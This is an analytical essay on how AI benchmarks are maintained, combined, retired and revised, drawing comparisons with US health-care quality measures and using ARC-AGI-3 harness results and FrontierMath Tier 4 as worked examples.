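| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

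The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result and come from different effort levels. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the adapter's score, and the small differences could be due to chance because ARC Prize ran each test only once.

### What each score can support

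OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explained that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and TNW admitted that it had made the same faulty comparison in its launch coverage.

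The score belongs to the combination of model and harness, because there is no single correct way to divide the 92-point gap between 7.8% and 99.9% into a part due to each. If we change the model first, Astra gains 55 points over Sol on the Standard harness, and the adapter adds another 37. If we change the harness first, and the adapter triples Sol's score on these games to about 23%, as it roughly did on the public ones, then the harness accounts for only 15 points and the new model for 77. The divisions differ because the adapter helps Astra much more than it helps Sol.

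Which figure to quote therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Appropriate score | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is better than Sol at these games | 62.7% against 7.8%, both on the Standard harness | Another shared harness might give a different gap |
| Astra can play these games almost perfectly | 99.9% | Requires OpenAI's memory features or something similar |
| Astra needs fewer actions than people | The adapter run at maximum effort, in which it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels | Applies to these games, which have fixed rules and goals |
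| Astra is better than every rival | Neither score alone | Rivals also need testing with their own best harnesses |
| Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Neither | ARC Prize explicitly does not claim this |

TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia, so Astra is not the only model to achieve a near-perfect result. The higher score is more informative for a safety assessment, and the Standard score would understate the risk if anyone could switch on the same features.

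OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings people use in practice. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the ARC-AGI-3 games through the minimal interface, and values testing every company under the same conditions. Its original reason for barring custom harnesses was that they might contain human solutions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

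That objection is weak against the adapter, since retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about particular games. The Standard harness isn't fully neutral either, because it favours models that are good at writing notes to themselves. ARC Prize published both results with labels, which is the best solution. A deployer should then look for the result from the set-up closest to its own. One whose software discards Astra's reasoning after every step has little reason to expect the 99.9% result.

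### Who pays for a benchmark's upkeep?

Developers who share a benchmark have an incentive to free ride, which means benefiting from work that others pay for. Suppose that checking a benchmark's answers would cost $200,000 and be worth $50,000 to each of ten developers. The check would be worth $500,000 in total, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay. The benchmark could easily stay in use with its mistakes uncorrected.

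A company with enough at stake may pay for an audit anyway, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. But it will choose the benchmarks and look for the faults that matter to it, and it can stop at any time.

American health care partly avoids this problem because CMS needs measures for its own programmes and maintains many of them at public expense. Private insurers can use these measures without contributing to their upkeep, which does no harm as long as CMS keeps maintaining them. The arrangement is less secure if CMS loses interest in a measure that others still use.

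Testing models can be expensive. The twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 at retail prices. Each cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows, and the policy does not explain the exception. The policy also restricts commercial models on the main ranking to those from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because ARC Prize believes such companies are under commercial pressure to make models that work beyond the benchmark. But this rule excludes small developers, who may have the most to gain from an independent result.

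ARC Prize has unusually detailed rules for an AI benchmark owner, so it makes a useful comparison with the duties of a health steward.

| Duty | Steward of an endorsed health measure | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | CMS pays for its own measures; other stewards have to find the money | Donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies |
| Keeping it current | Checks at least once a year, and reports changes to the endorsing body | Releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year |
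| Outside review | A committee votes on the measure and returns to it every five years | Three academics review the policy and methods, but not each result |
| Complaints | Public comments, and appeals against endorsement | An email address, with no formal appeal against a score |
| Misconduct | The committee can withdraw endorsement | The board can remove results and ban a developer |

The largest difference is that an outside body can discipline a health steward by withdrawing its endorsement, whereas ARC Prize wrote its own rules and can change them. Outsiders have some means of checking ARC Prize's work because it publishes its testing software and game replays. Most benchmarks have no comparable policy, and their authors may have moved on to other research.

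ARC Prize changed its practice after OpenAI's criticism. It doesn't attribute its new Provider Adapter harness to the July post, but the harness uses the two features that OpenAI had asked evaluators to use. A steward has to be careful when a company it tests proposes new conditions. Here the danger was limited because ARC Prize kept the old test and reported the two results separately.

Responsibility for correcting published scores is less clear. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. That may be true, but a reader who copied the table before a revision would have a figure OpenAI had since replaced. Vincent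 Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies state what changed when they revise a score. The company that publishes a table should do this even for its rivals' scores, since only it knows why the figures changed.

### When those being judged pay the judge

A steward or reviewer has a conflict of interest if an honest judgement could harm its own income or the interests of its funders. This can happen even when public money pays for the work. The US health department paid NQF to review measures and advise on their use, while CMS, an agency of the same department, owned some of those measures and wanted to adopt them. NQF therefore had a financial reason to avoid offending the department.

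The Measure Applications Partnership had several safeguards against this. More than 60 organisations, 40 individual experts and nine federal agencies took part. NQF invited nominations publicly, broadcast the meetings and asked for comments on the recommendations. NQF's board could examine the partnership's procedures but did not review its advice to the department. These safeguards made it harder to suppress criticism, although they did not remove the financial dependence. In its 2011 report, the partnership openly criticised Medicare's proposed measures for ignoring patients' experience of care and including duplicates.

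ARC Prize has a more direct conflict of interest because AI companies are among its donors and it tests their models. It names its donors publicly and does not give them access to private tasks or control over when it publishes results. If a model is already public, ARC Prize must publish the results within 30 days after testing ends. Staff and board members must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or prospective jobs at companies whose models it tests, and stay out of decisions about those companies.

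These are sensible rules, but ARC Prize still depends on its donors' goodwill. A company could stop giving after a bad result without asking for a better one. Payments from many companies, fixed for several years, would reduce this risk. They would also reduce free riding if every company that advertised a score had to contribute.

The rules also don't cover a steward's praise for companies' results. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested" and describing its performance as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation omits that the result came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize makes that clear in its own article, and nothing suggests that OpenAI paid for the endorsement. But a steward that insists on labelling every score by harness could apply the same rule to the quotations it gives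 companies for their advertising.

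## Which measures a set should hold and when to retire one

A steward can keep a measure accurate and up to date, but someone else usually combines measures into a set. Valid measures, or "indicators", do not guarantee a valid set, as Schang, Blotenberg and Boywitt (2021) point out in *What makes a good quality indicator set?* Suppose a health ministry judges maternity care by ten valid measures, nine of them about caesarean sections. A hospital could score well while neglecting most of the women who give birth there.

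### Content validity

Schang and her co-authors, who work at Germany's federal institute for health care quality, borrow the term "content validity" from psychological testing. It means how well a set's contents reflect what the set is supposed to measure. They reviewed 62 studies of what makes a good set and counted how many addressed each part of content validity.

| Property | What it requires | Studies that addressed it |
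|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The set has measures for all the relevant parts of the subject | 44 (71%) |
| Proportional representation | The number of measures for each part matches its importance | 19 (31%) |
| No irrelevant content | Every measure concerns the subject | 31 (50%) |
| All three | | 9 (15%) |

The maternity set fails on proportional representation and probably on coverage too. If the ministry added a measure of waiting times for eye surgery, the set would also have irrelevant content.

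Coverage has both breadth and depth. For example, a set of measures for hospital care is broad if it includes safety, effectiveness and patients' experience, and it has depth on safety if it covers infections, falls and medication errors. Of the 62 studies, 35 considered breadth but only nine considered depth.

The review included only studies that discussed sets of measures as a whole, so the 15% figure comes from authors who were already thinking about the problem. But the figure reflects what they reported, and a committee might have chosen a balanced set without explaining how.

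Many of the studies (42) checked for a mixture of structure, process and outcome measures, as the Measure Applications Partnership did. Schang and colleagues warn that this mixture does not ensure coverage. A set could have one measure of each kind, all on patient safety, and none on whether treatments work. People choosing a set first need a framework that lists the parts of the subject, and the set can only be as good as that framework. Only 27 of the studies mentioned using one.

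### The Institute of Medicine's core set

The Institute of Medicine's 2015 committee tried to choose a set for the health of the whole United States. CMS's inventory alone then listed nearly 1,700 measures in use. The committee had six criteria for each core measure:

- it concerns something important for health;
- a better score means real progress;
- people without medical training can understand it;
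- it is technically sound;
- it can encourage improvement beyond one narrow service;
- it is useful at several levels, from a town to the nation.

The set as a whole had to span the health system, focus on outcomes, be meaningful to ordinary people and be useful at several levels. It also had to be no larger than necessary and "representative" of the country's main health problems.

The committee thought fewer than five measures would be too few and 50 or 100 would be too many. At one point its draft had more than 50. It settled on 15 and chose the best figure then available for each.

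| Domain | Subject | Figure used for the time being |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Length of life | Life expectancy at birth |
| | Well-being | People's own reports of their health |
| | Overweight and obesity | Body mass index |
| | Addictive behaviour | Deaths from addiction |
| | Unintended pregnancy | Teenage pregnancy rate |
| | Healthy communities | High school graduation rate |
| Quality of care | Preventive services | Childhood immunisation rate |
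| | Access to care | People with unmet medical needs |
| | Patient safety | Infections acquired in hospital |
| | Evidence-based care | Preventable hospital admissions |
| | Care that matches patients' goals | Satisfaction with clinicians' communication |
| Cost of care | Burden on individuals | High spending relative to income |
| | Burden on the population | Health spending per person |
| Engaged people | Individual engagement | Health literacy |
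| | Community engagement | Social support |

The subjects cover a wide range, but some of the figures measure them poorly. The teenage pregnancy rate leaves out unintended pregnancies among adults and, because the committee calculated it from births, pregnancies that did not end in birth. Preventable admissions reflect only hospital care and are not tied to particular clinical guidelines. The committee acknowledged this but still considered the figure useful. A set can therefore list a broad range of subjects but measure them much less completely.

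The committee also listed 39 "related priority measures", such as smoking rates and blood pressure control, for people who need more detail. With the core measures, that makes 54, slightly more than the number the committee had rejected as too many. But nobody has to use all 39, so a cardiac clinic can use those on heart disease and ignore those on drinking water.

### How small can a set be?

The best argument for a small set is that a few measures may provide most of the benefit. The Institute of Medicine cites a 2014 analysis by Meltzer and Chung of 13 federal quality indicators, in which seven accounted for 93% of the total health benefit. A programme that dropped the other six would cut the number of measures by nearly half and lose only 7% of the benefit.

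This is one estimate for one group of indicators, and it may not stay true, because the benefit of a measure depends partly on how much care can still improve. If hospitals came close to perfect on the leading seven, most of the remaining benefit might come from the six the programme had dropped.

Choosing indicators by health benefit can also leave some groups of patients uncovered. Suppose the six weaker indicators were the only ones about children. Dropping them would lose little total benefit, but parents could no longer use the set to judge a hospital. The committee's test of representativeness has the same weakness. The test excluded care for rare diseases because few people have any one of them, so care for those patients could get worse with little effect on the core set's results.

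Schang and colleagues note that leaving out relevant measures to save money or to focus on "essential" ones reduces content validity. Adding measures doesn't guarantee content validity, since a programme could add 20 on surgery and still have none on mental health.

A programme that can afford only a few measures could make a narrower claim. Five measures might be enough to judge preparation for bowel cancer surgery, but they would be a poor basis for rating "hospital quality". The programme could also measure some subjects only every third year, which would keep them in the set at a lower cost, though problems would take longer to show up.

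### Overlap and combined indexes

Two measures are redundant if a person who knows one score can predict the other. Only eight of the 62 studies in the German review mentioned avoiding redundancy. Avoiding it matters more for AI benchmarks because a capable model tends to do well on many of them.

Whether overlap is wasteful depends on what the scores are for. Suppose ten benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with each of the others. Printing ten separate scores adds little to one, since they mostly put the models in the same order. But averaging them gives a more reliable estimate of whatever they have in common. For *k* benchmarks with an average correlation of *r*, after putting them all on the same scale, the reliability of the average is:

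reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is 0.80 with one benchmark, 0.92 with three and 0.98 with ten. So an index of general ability gains a good deal from the second and third benchmarks and little from the last seven. If the index should also cover other abilities, the money saved by leaving out those seven could fund tests of those abilities.

A combined index such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives readers one number to follow, but it hides differences between models. If model A scores 90% on programming, 90% on mathematics and 30% on refusing dangerous requests, its average is 70%. Model B, with 70% on all three, has the same average. A company that wants a programming assistant for its own engineers might prefer model A, but model A would be a bad choice for a public chatbot.

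The weights in a combined measure can also hide a large change in one component. The Institute of Medicine's figure for addiction combines deaths from smoking, drugs and alcohol, and about 88% of the deaths are from smoking. If drug deaths doubled, the rate would rise only from about 226 to 243 per 100,000 people. The committee rounded 226 to 200 and would have rounded 243 to 200 as well, so the published rate would not have shown the increase.

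The committee nevertheless favoured combined measures, partly because their owners can adjust the weights as priorities change instead of adding more measures. Adjusting the weights is useful, but it changes what the combined score means, so the owner should recalculate earlier scores with the new weights and keep publishing the separate results.

Overlap is more worrying when a benchmark is supposed to measure something different, as with the "safetywashing" that Eriksson and colleagues described. A set with five capability benchmarks and one safety benchmark that mainly tracks general ability seems to cover safety, but it may effectively contain six capability benchmarks. Anyone choosing a set could check this by comparing the safety scores of models with similar general ability. If the scores hardly differ, or differ only by chance, the benchmark adds little information about safety.

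The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are compared. Across several years of models, almost any two benchmarks will correlate because newer models are better at most things. The correlation may be much lower among the models a buyer is choosing between today. Even a high correlation is not always a reason to drop a safety benchmark, because a developer might later build a model that is more capable but less safe, and the benchmark would be one of the few ways to notice.

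### What prominent AI benchmarks leave out

The benchmarks that AI developers most often advertise form an unofficial core set that nobody chose for coverage. The top three in Baack and colleagues' ranking test school mathematics, science and programming. In *Harder than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) looked for the difficulty of working inside an organisation, which such tests tend to omit.

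One of their examples is an employee who has to work out colleagues' official starting dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom disagree or can't share what they know. A benchmark that supplied all the facts at the start would test only the calculation.

Barres and colleagues divided this kind of difficulty into six dimensions and examined 997 benchmarks. Of these, 522 were prominent, meaning they appeared in one of two industry indexes, were singled out at a leading conference, or were reported by at least two of five large developers. A benchmark "claims" a dimension if its tasks, environment or grading include it, and "measures" it if its results show model performance on that dimension separately.

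| Dimension | Example | Prominent benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A colleague has a fact the model needs, or two sources conflict | 66 (13%) |
| Changing conditions | A customer changes the order halfway through | 45 (9%) |
| Incentives | A supplier wants a higher price | 44 (8%) |
| Timing | The model has to wait for a reply before a deadline | 34 (7%) |
| Authority | A manager has to approve a purchase | 27 (5%) |
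| Interdependence | Two teams have to adjust their work to each other | 19 (4%) |
| At least one of these | | 118 (23%) |

Only 81 of the prominent benchmarks (16%) measured any of the dimensions separately. In the others, a model that calculated correctly but did not get approval might fail, and its overall score would not show why.

Coverage was also shallow. All 27 benchmarks with an authority dimension used formal authority, most often a written policy that the model had to follow. Only four had a colleague who held information the model needed. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both built from real professional work, covered none of the six dimensions because the model works alone with the relevant materials.

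The 23% figure is not a failure rate, because a chemistry benchmark has no reason to include a manager and nobody has established what share of benchmarks should. Leaving managers out matters if someone uses a set of these benchmarks to decide whether AI can do whole jobs. The share that includes a manager has risen from one of 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of 129 published in 2026.

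Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks that involved organisations or games, including 48 of the prominent ones, and 402 of the 523 (77%) claimed at least one dimension. A committee that wanted better coverage could start by choosing from these 402, although a game with rival players may be very different from an office.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded each benchmark from its paper or web page and had to support every positive answer with a quotation. When the researchers ran it again on 40 benchmarks, 94% of its answers about claims were the same, which shows consistency but not accuracy. It could also have missed features that a paper did not describe. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that may benefit from demand for new benchmarks, and one of them created a benchmark that the paper uses as a good example. The rarest dimensions would probably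 still be rare after a careful human check, but the exact percentages might change.

### Medicare's test for a topped-out measure

A set that only ever grows will eventually be too large, so its owners also need rules for removing measures. The most obvious candidates are those on which nearly everyone does well. Medicare has a statistical test for this, which FindLaw reproduces from the rules for day-surgery centres. A measure is topped out if it meets both of these conditions:

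1. The scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable, meaning that they differ by less than two standard errors of the full data set.
2. The truncated coefficient of variation is no more than 0.10. To calculate it, remove the top and bottom 5% of scores, then divide the standard deviation of the rest by their mean.

CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) applied the test to 14 measures for kidney dialysis centres. One was the percentage of patients who received enough dialysis. Centres at the 75th percentile scored 96.0% and those at the 90th scored 97.7%. The truncated coefficient was 0.04, so the measure met the second condition. But the 1.7-point gap between the two percentiles was about 20 times the standard error of 0.084 points, so the measure was not topped out. The other 13 measures were not topped out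 either.

The standard error was tiny because the data covered 6,101 centres. It is probably the standard error of the centres' average score. If so, it would be about ten times as large with 60 centres and the same spread of scores. With slightly fewer than 60, the measure would count as topped out, even though patients would have as much to gain as before.

The second condition is also easy to get wrong. CMS printed a coefficient of less than 0.01 for the dialysis centres' infection ratio, but the mean of 0.964 and standard deviation of 0.57 in the same table give 0.59. The mistake didn't change the result because the measure failed the first condition.

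### Applying the test to benchmark scores

Suppose 20 models score 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 83, 85, 87, 88, 89, 90, 91, 92, 93, 93, 94, 94, 95, 95 and 96% on a benchmark. The benchmark is topped out by Medicare's test. The 75th percentile is about 93.3 and the 90th is 95, a gap of about 1.7 points. The standard error of the mean is 2.1 points, so the gap is well within two standard errors. After removing the highest and lowest scores, the mean is 87.3 and the standard deviation is 7.5, giving a coefficient of variation of 0.09.

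That verdict is reasonable for a developer comparing its best model with its rivals' best, but the benchmark is still useful to a company choosing between two cheap models that score 70% and 87%. Whether to retire a benchmark therefore depends on its use, and one could be dropped from a ranking of leading models but kept in a buyer's guide to small ones.

The test can mislead in other ways:

- **The number of models matters.** With 200 models and the same spread of scores, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points and the benchmark would no longer be topped out.
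- **Neither condition requires high scores.** If every model scored between 39% and 41%, the benchmark could pass both tests, although the models had failed most of it.
- **Small differences can be serious.** Suppose models refuse between 98% and 99.5% of requests for help with weapons. The coefficient for refusals is tiny, but the worst model gives help four times as often as the best. If we calculated the coefficient from the failures instead, it would be much larger.
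- **The scores may not be representative.** If developers report a benchmark only when they do well on it, it will look topped out before it is.

Medicare's payment scheme for clinicians deals with the second problem by also looking at the level of performance. According to Healthmonix's *2021 Topped Out MIPS Quality Measures*, a measure counts as topped out only if its median score is at least 95%. In 2021, clinicians could earn at most seven points for such a measure, and CMS could remove it in the fourth year if it had been topped out for three years in a row. "Extremely topped-out" measures had a separate rule. The delay gives clinicians time to find a replacement, but it is too long for AI benchmarks, some of which go from very hard to nearly solved in little more than a year.

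A measure can also be considered for removal when scores are low. CustomsMobile's *HHVBP Measure removal factors* reproduces the grounds for removal in home health care, which include improvement that does not help patients, conflict with current clinical guidelines, and the availability of a measure that applies more broadly.

Hospitals may do well on a topped-out measure partly because someone is checking, so removing it is risky. A programme could measure a random sample of hospitals again two years later and bring the measure back if performance had fallen. Similarly, a developer may stop advertising its 99% score on a refusal benchmark, but it should still run the test on each new model in case a change in training has undone the earlier work.

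### How many AI benchmarks have saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. It defines a benchmark as saturated if the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest achievable score. If the scores are close together but far below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better kind of model might spread them out again.

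Their saturation index is based on the gap between the best score and the fifth best. They divide this gap by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, and the index is exp(−*R*²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. They count 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high.

The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth best gets 86%. The ordinary standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, which gives an index of 0.05, or low saturation. But to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so they treat this benchmark as if it had 20 questions. That raises the standard error to about 10 points and the index to 0.86, or high saturation.

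They tested this choice by using the full number of questions. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking was very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more useful for showing which benchmarks are closer to saturation than that nearly half of them are saturated. The index also does not check separately whether scores are near a ceiling, so some of the 29 may only have stagnated.

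Akhtar and colleagues then looked for features that might delay saturation.

| Feature | What they found | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 54.5% of those over five years old | Weak, since the simple trend was not statistically significant, though age also mattered in their joint analysis |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated | Partly built in, because the index uses the number of questions |
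| Private questions | No clear difference between private and public benchmarks | Very weak, with only four private benchmarks |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference from multiple choice | Better, with 31 open-ended and 28 closed benchmarks of similar age |
| Questions written or chosen by experts | Less saturation at similar ages | Suggestive, though age may still explain some of it |

The finding about private questions needs particular caution because the paper advises benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy. The advice is sensible, since models can get better at a test without seeing it, but four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. ARC-AGI, one of the paper's examples of an expert-made benchmark that had lasted, has aged quickly. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's first version.

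Saturation can mean that a benchmark has served its purpose, as when a valid test of whether models can add up invoices shows that they all can. But scores can also plateau because of faulty questions, as with SWE-bench Verified, so a benchmark's steward should look at the remaining failures before retiring it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing confidence intervals and the spread of the leading scores. They also want creators to set rules for revision and retirement when they design a benchmark, which makes it harder to keep one going just because people are used to it.

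### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, was corrected and saturated in little more than a year. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. The tier then had 50 problems, so the model had solved two or three.

Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected tier had distinguished between leading models for about three months.

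The scores of 5% and 97.6% come from different sets of problems, but the correction cannot explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a score of 5% on all of them would have been only about 9% on the sound ones. And if the 43 problems were all in the original set of 50 and Astra would have failed the other seven, it would still have scored 84% on that set.

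A small improvement to a benchmark may not justify revising it, because revisions can make scores hard to compare. If one model scored 70% on the old version in May and another scored 85% on the new version in July, the 15-point difference might come from the models, the revision or both. The Institute of Medicine describes the same problem in health, where new reporting requirements can make one year's figures impossible to compare with the next year's.

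The usual remedy is for the steward to run several models on both versions. In this invented example, model D is no longer available and model E is new.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% |
| B | 60% | 69% |
| C | 70% | 80% |
| D | 40% | Not tested (about 47% by the link) |
| E | Not tested | 85% |

For the three models tested on both versions, the new score is 1.1 times the old score plus 3 points. This formula gives an estimate of 47% for model D on the new version. It also shows that E is only 5 points ahead of C, whereas comparing C's old score with E's new one would suggest a gain of 15.

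A real link would fit the scores less neatly, and three models are too few to rely on. The steward should test models with a wide range of scores, use the same harness for both versions and publish the uncertainty of the estimates. The link will be unreliable near the top of the scale, where models can't gain many more points on either version. D's estimate is also less certain than it looks, because D's old score is below those of all three models used to make the link.

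If the steward has kept every model's answers, it can often rescore them instead of using a formula. It applies the corrected answer key to the old answers on problems that are worded the same in both versions. This works even for models that are no longer available, but not for problems whose wording has changed, because nobody knows how an old model would have answered the new question.
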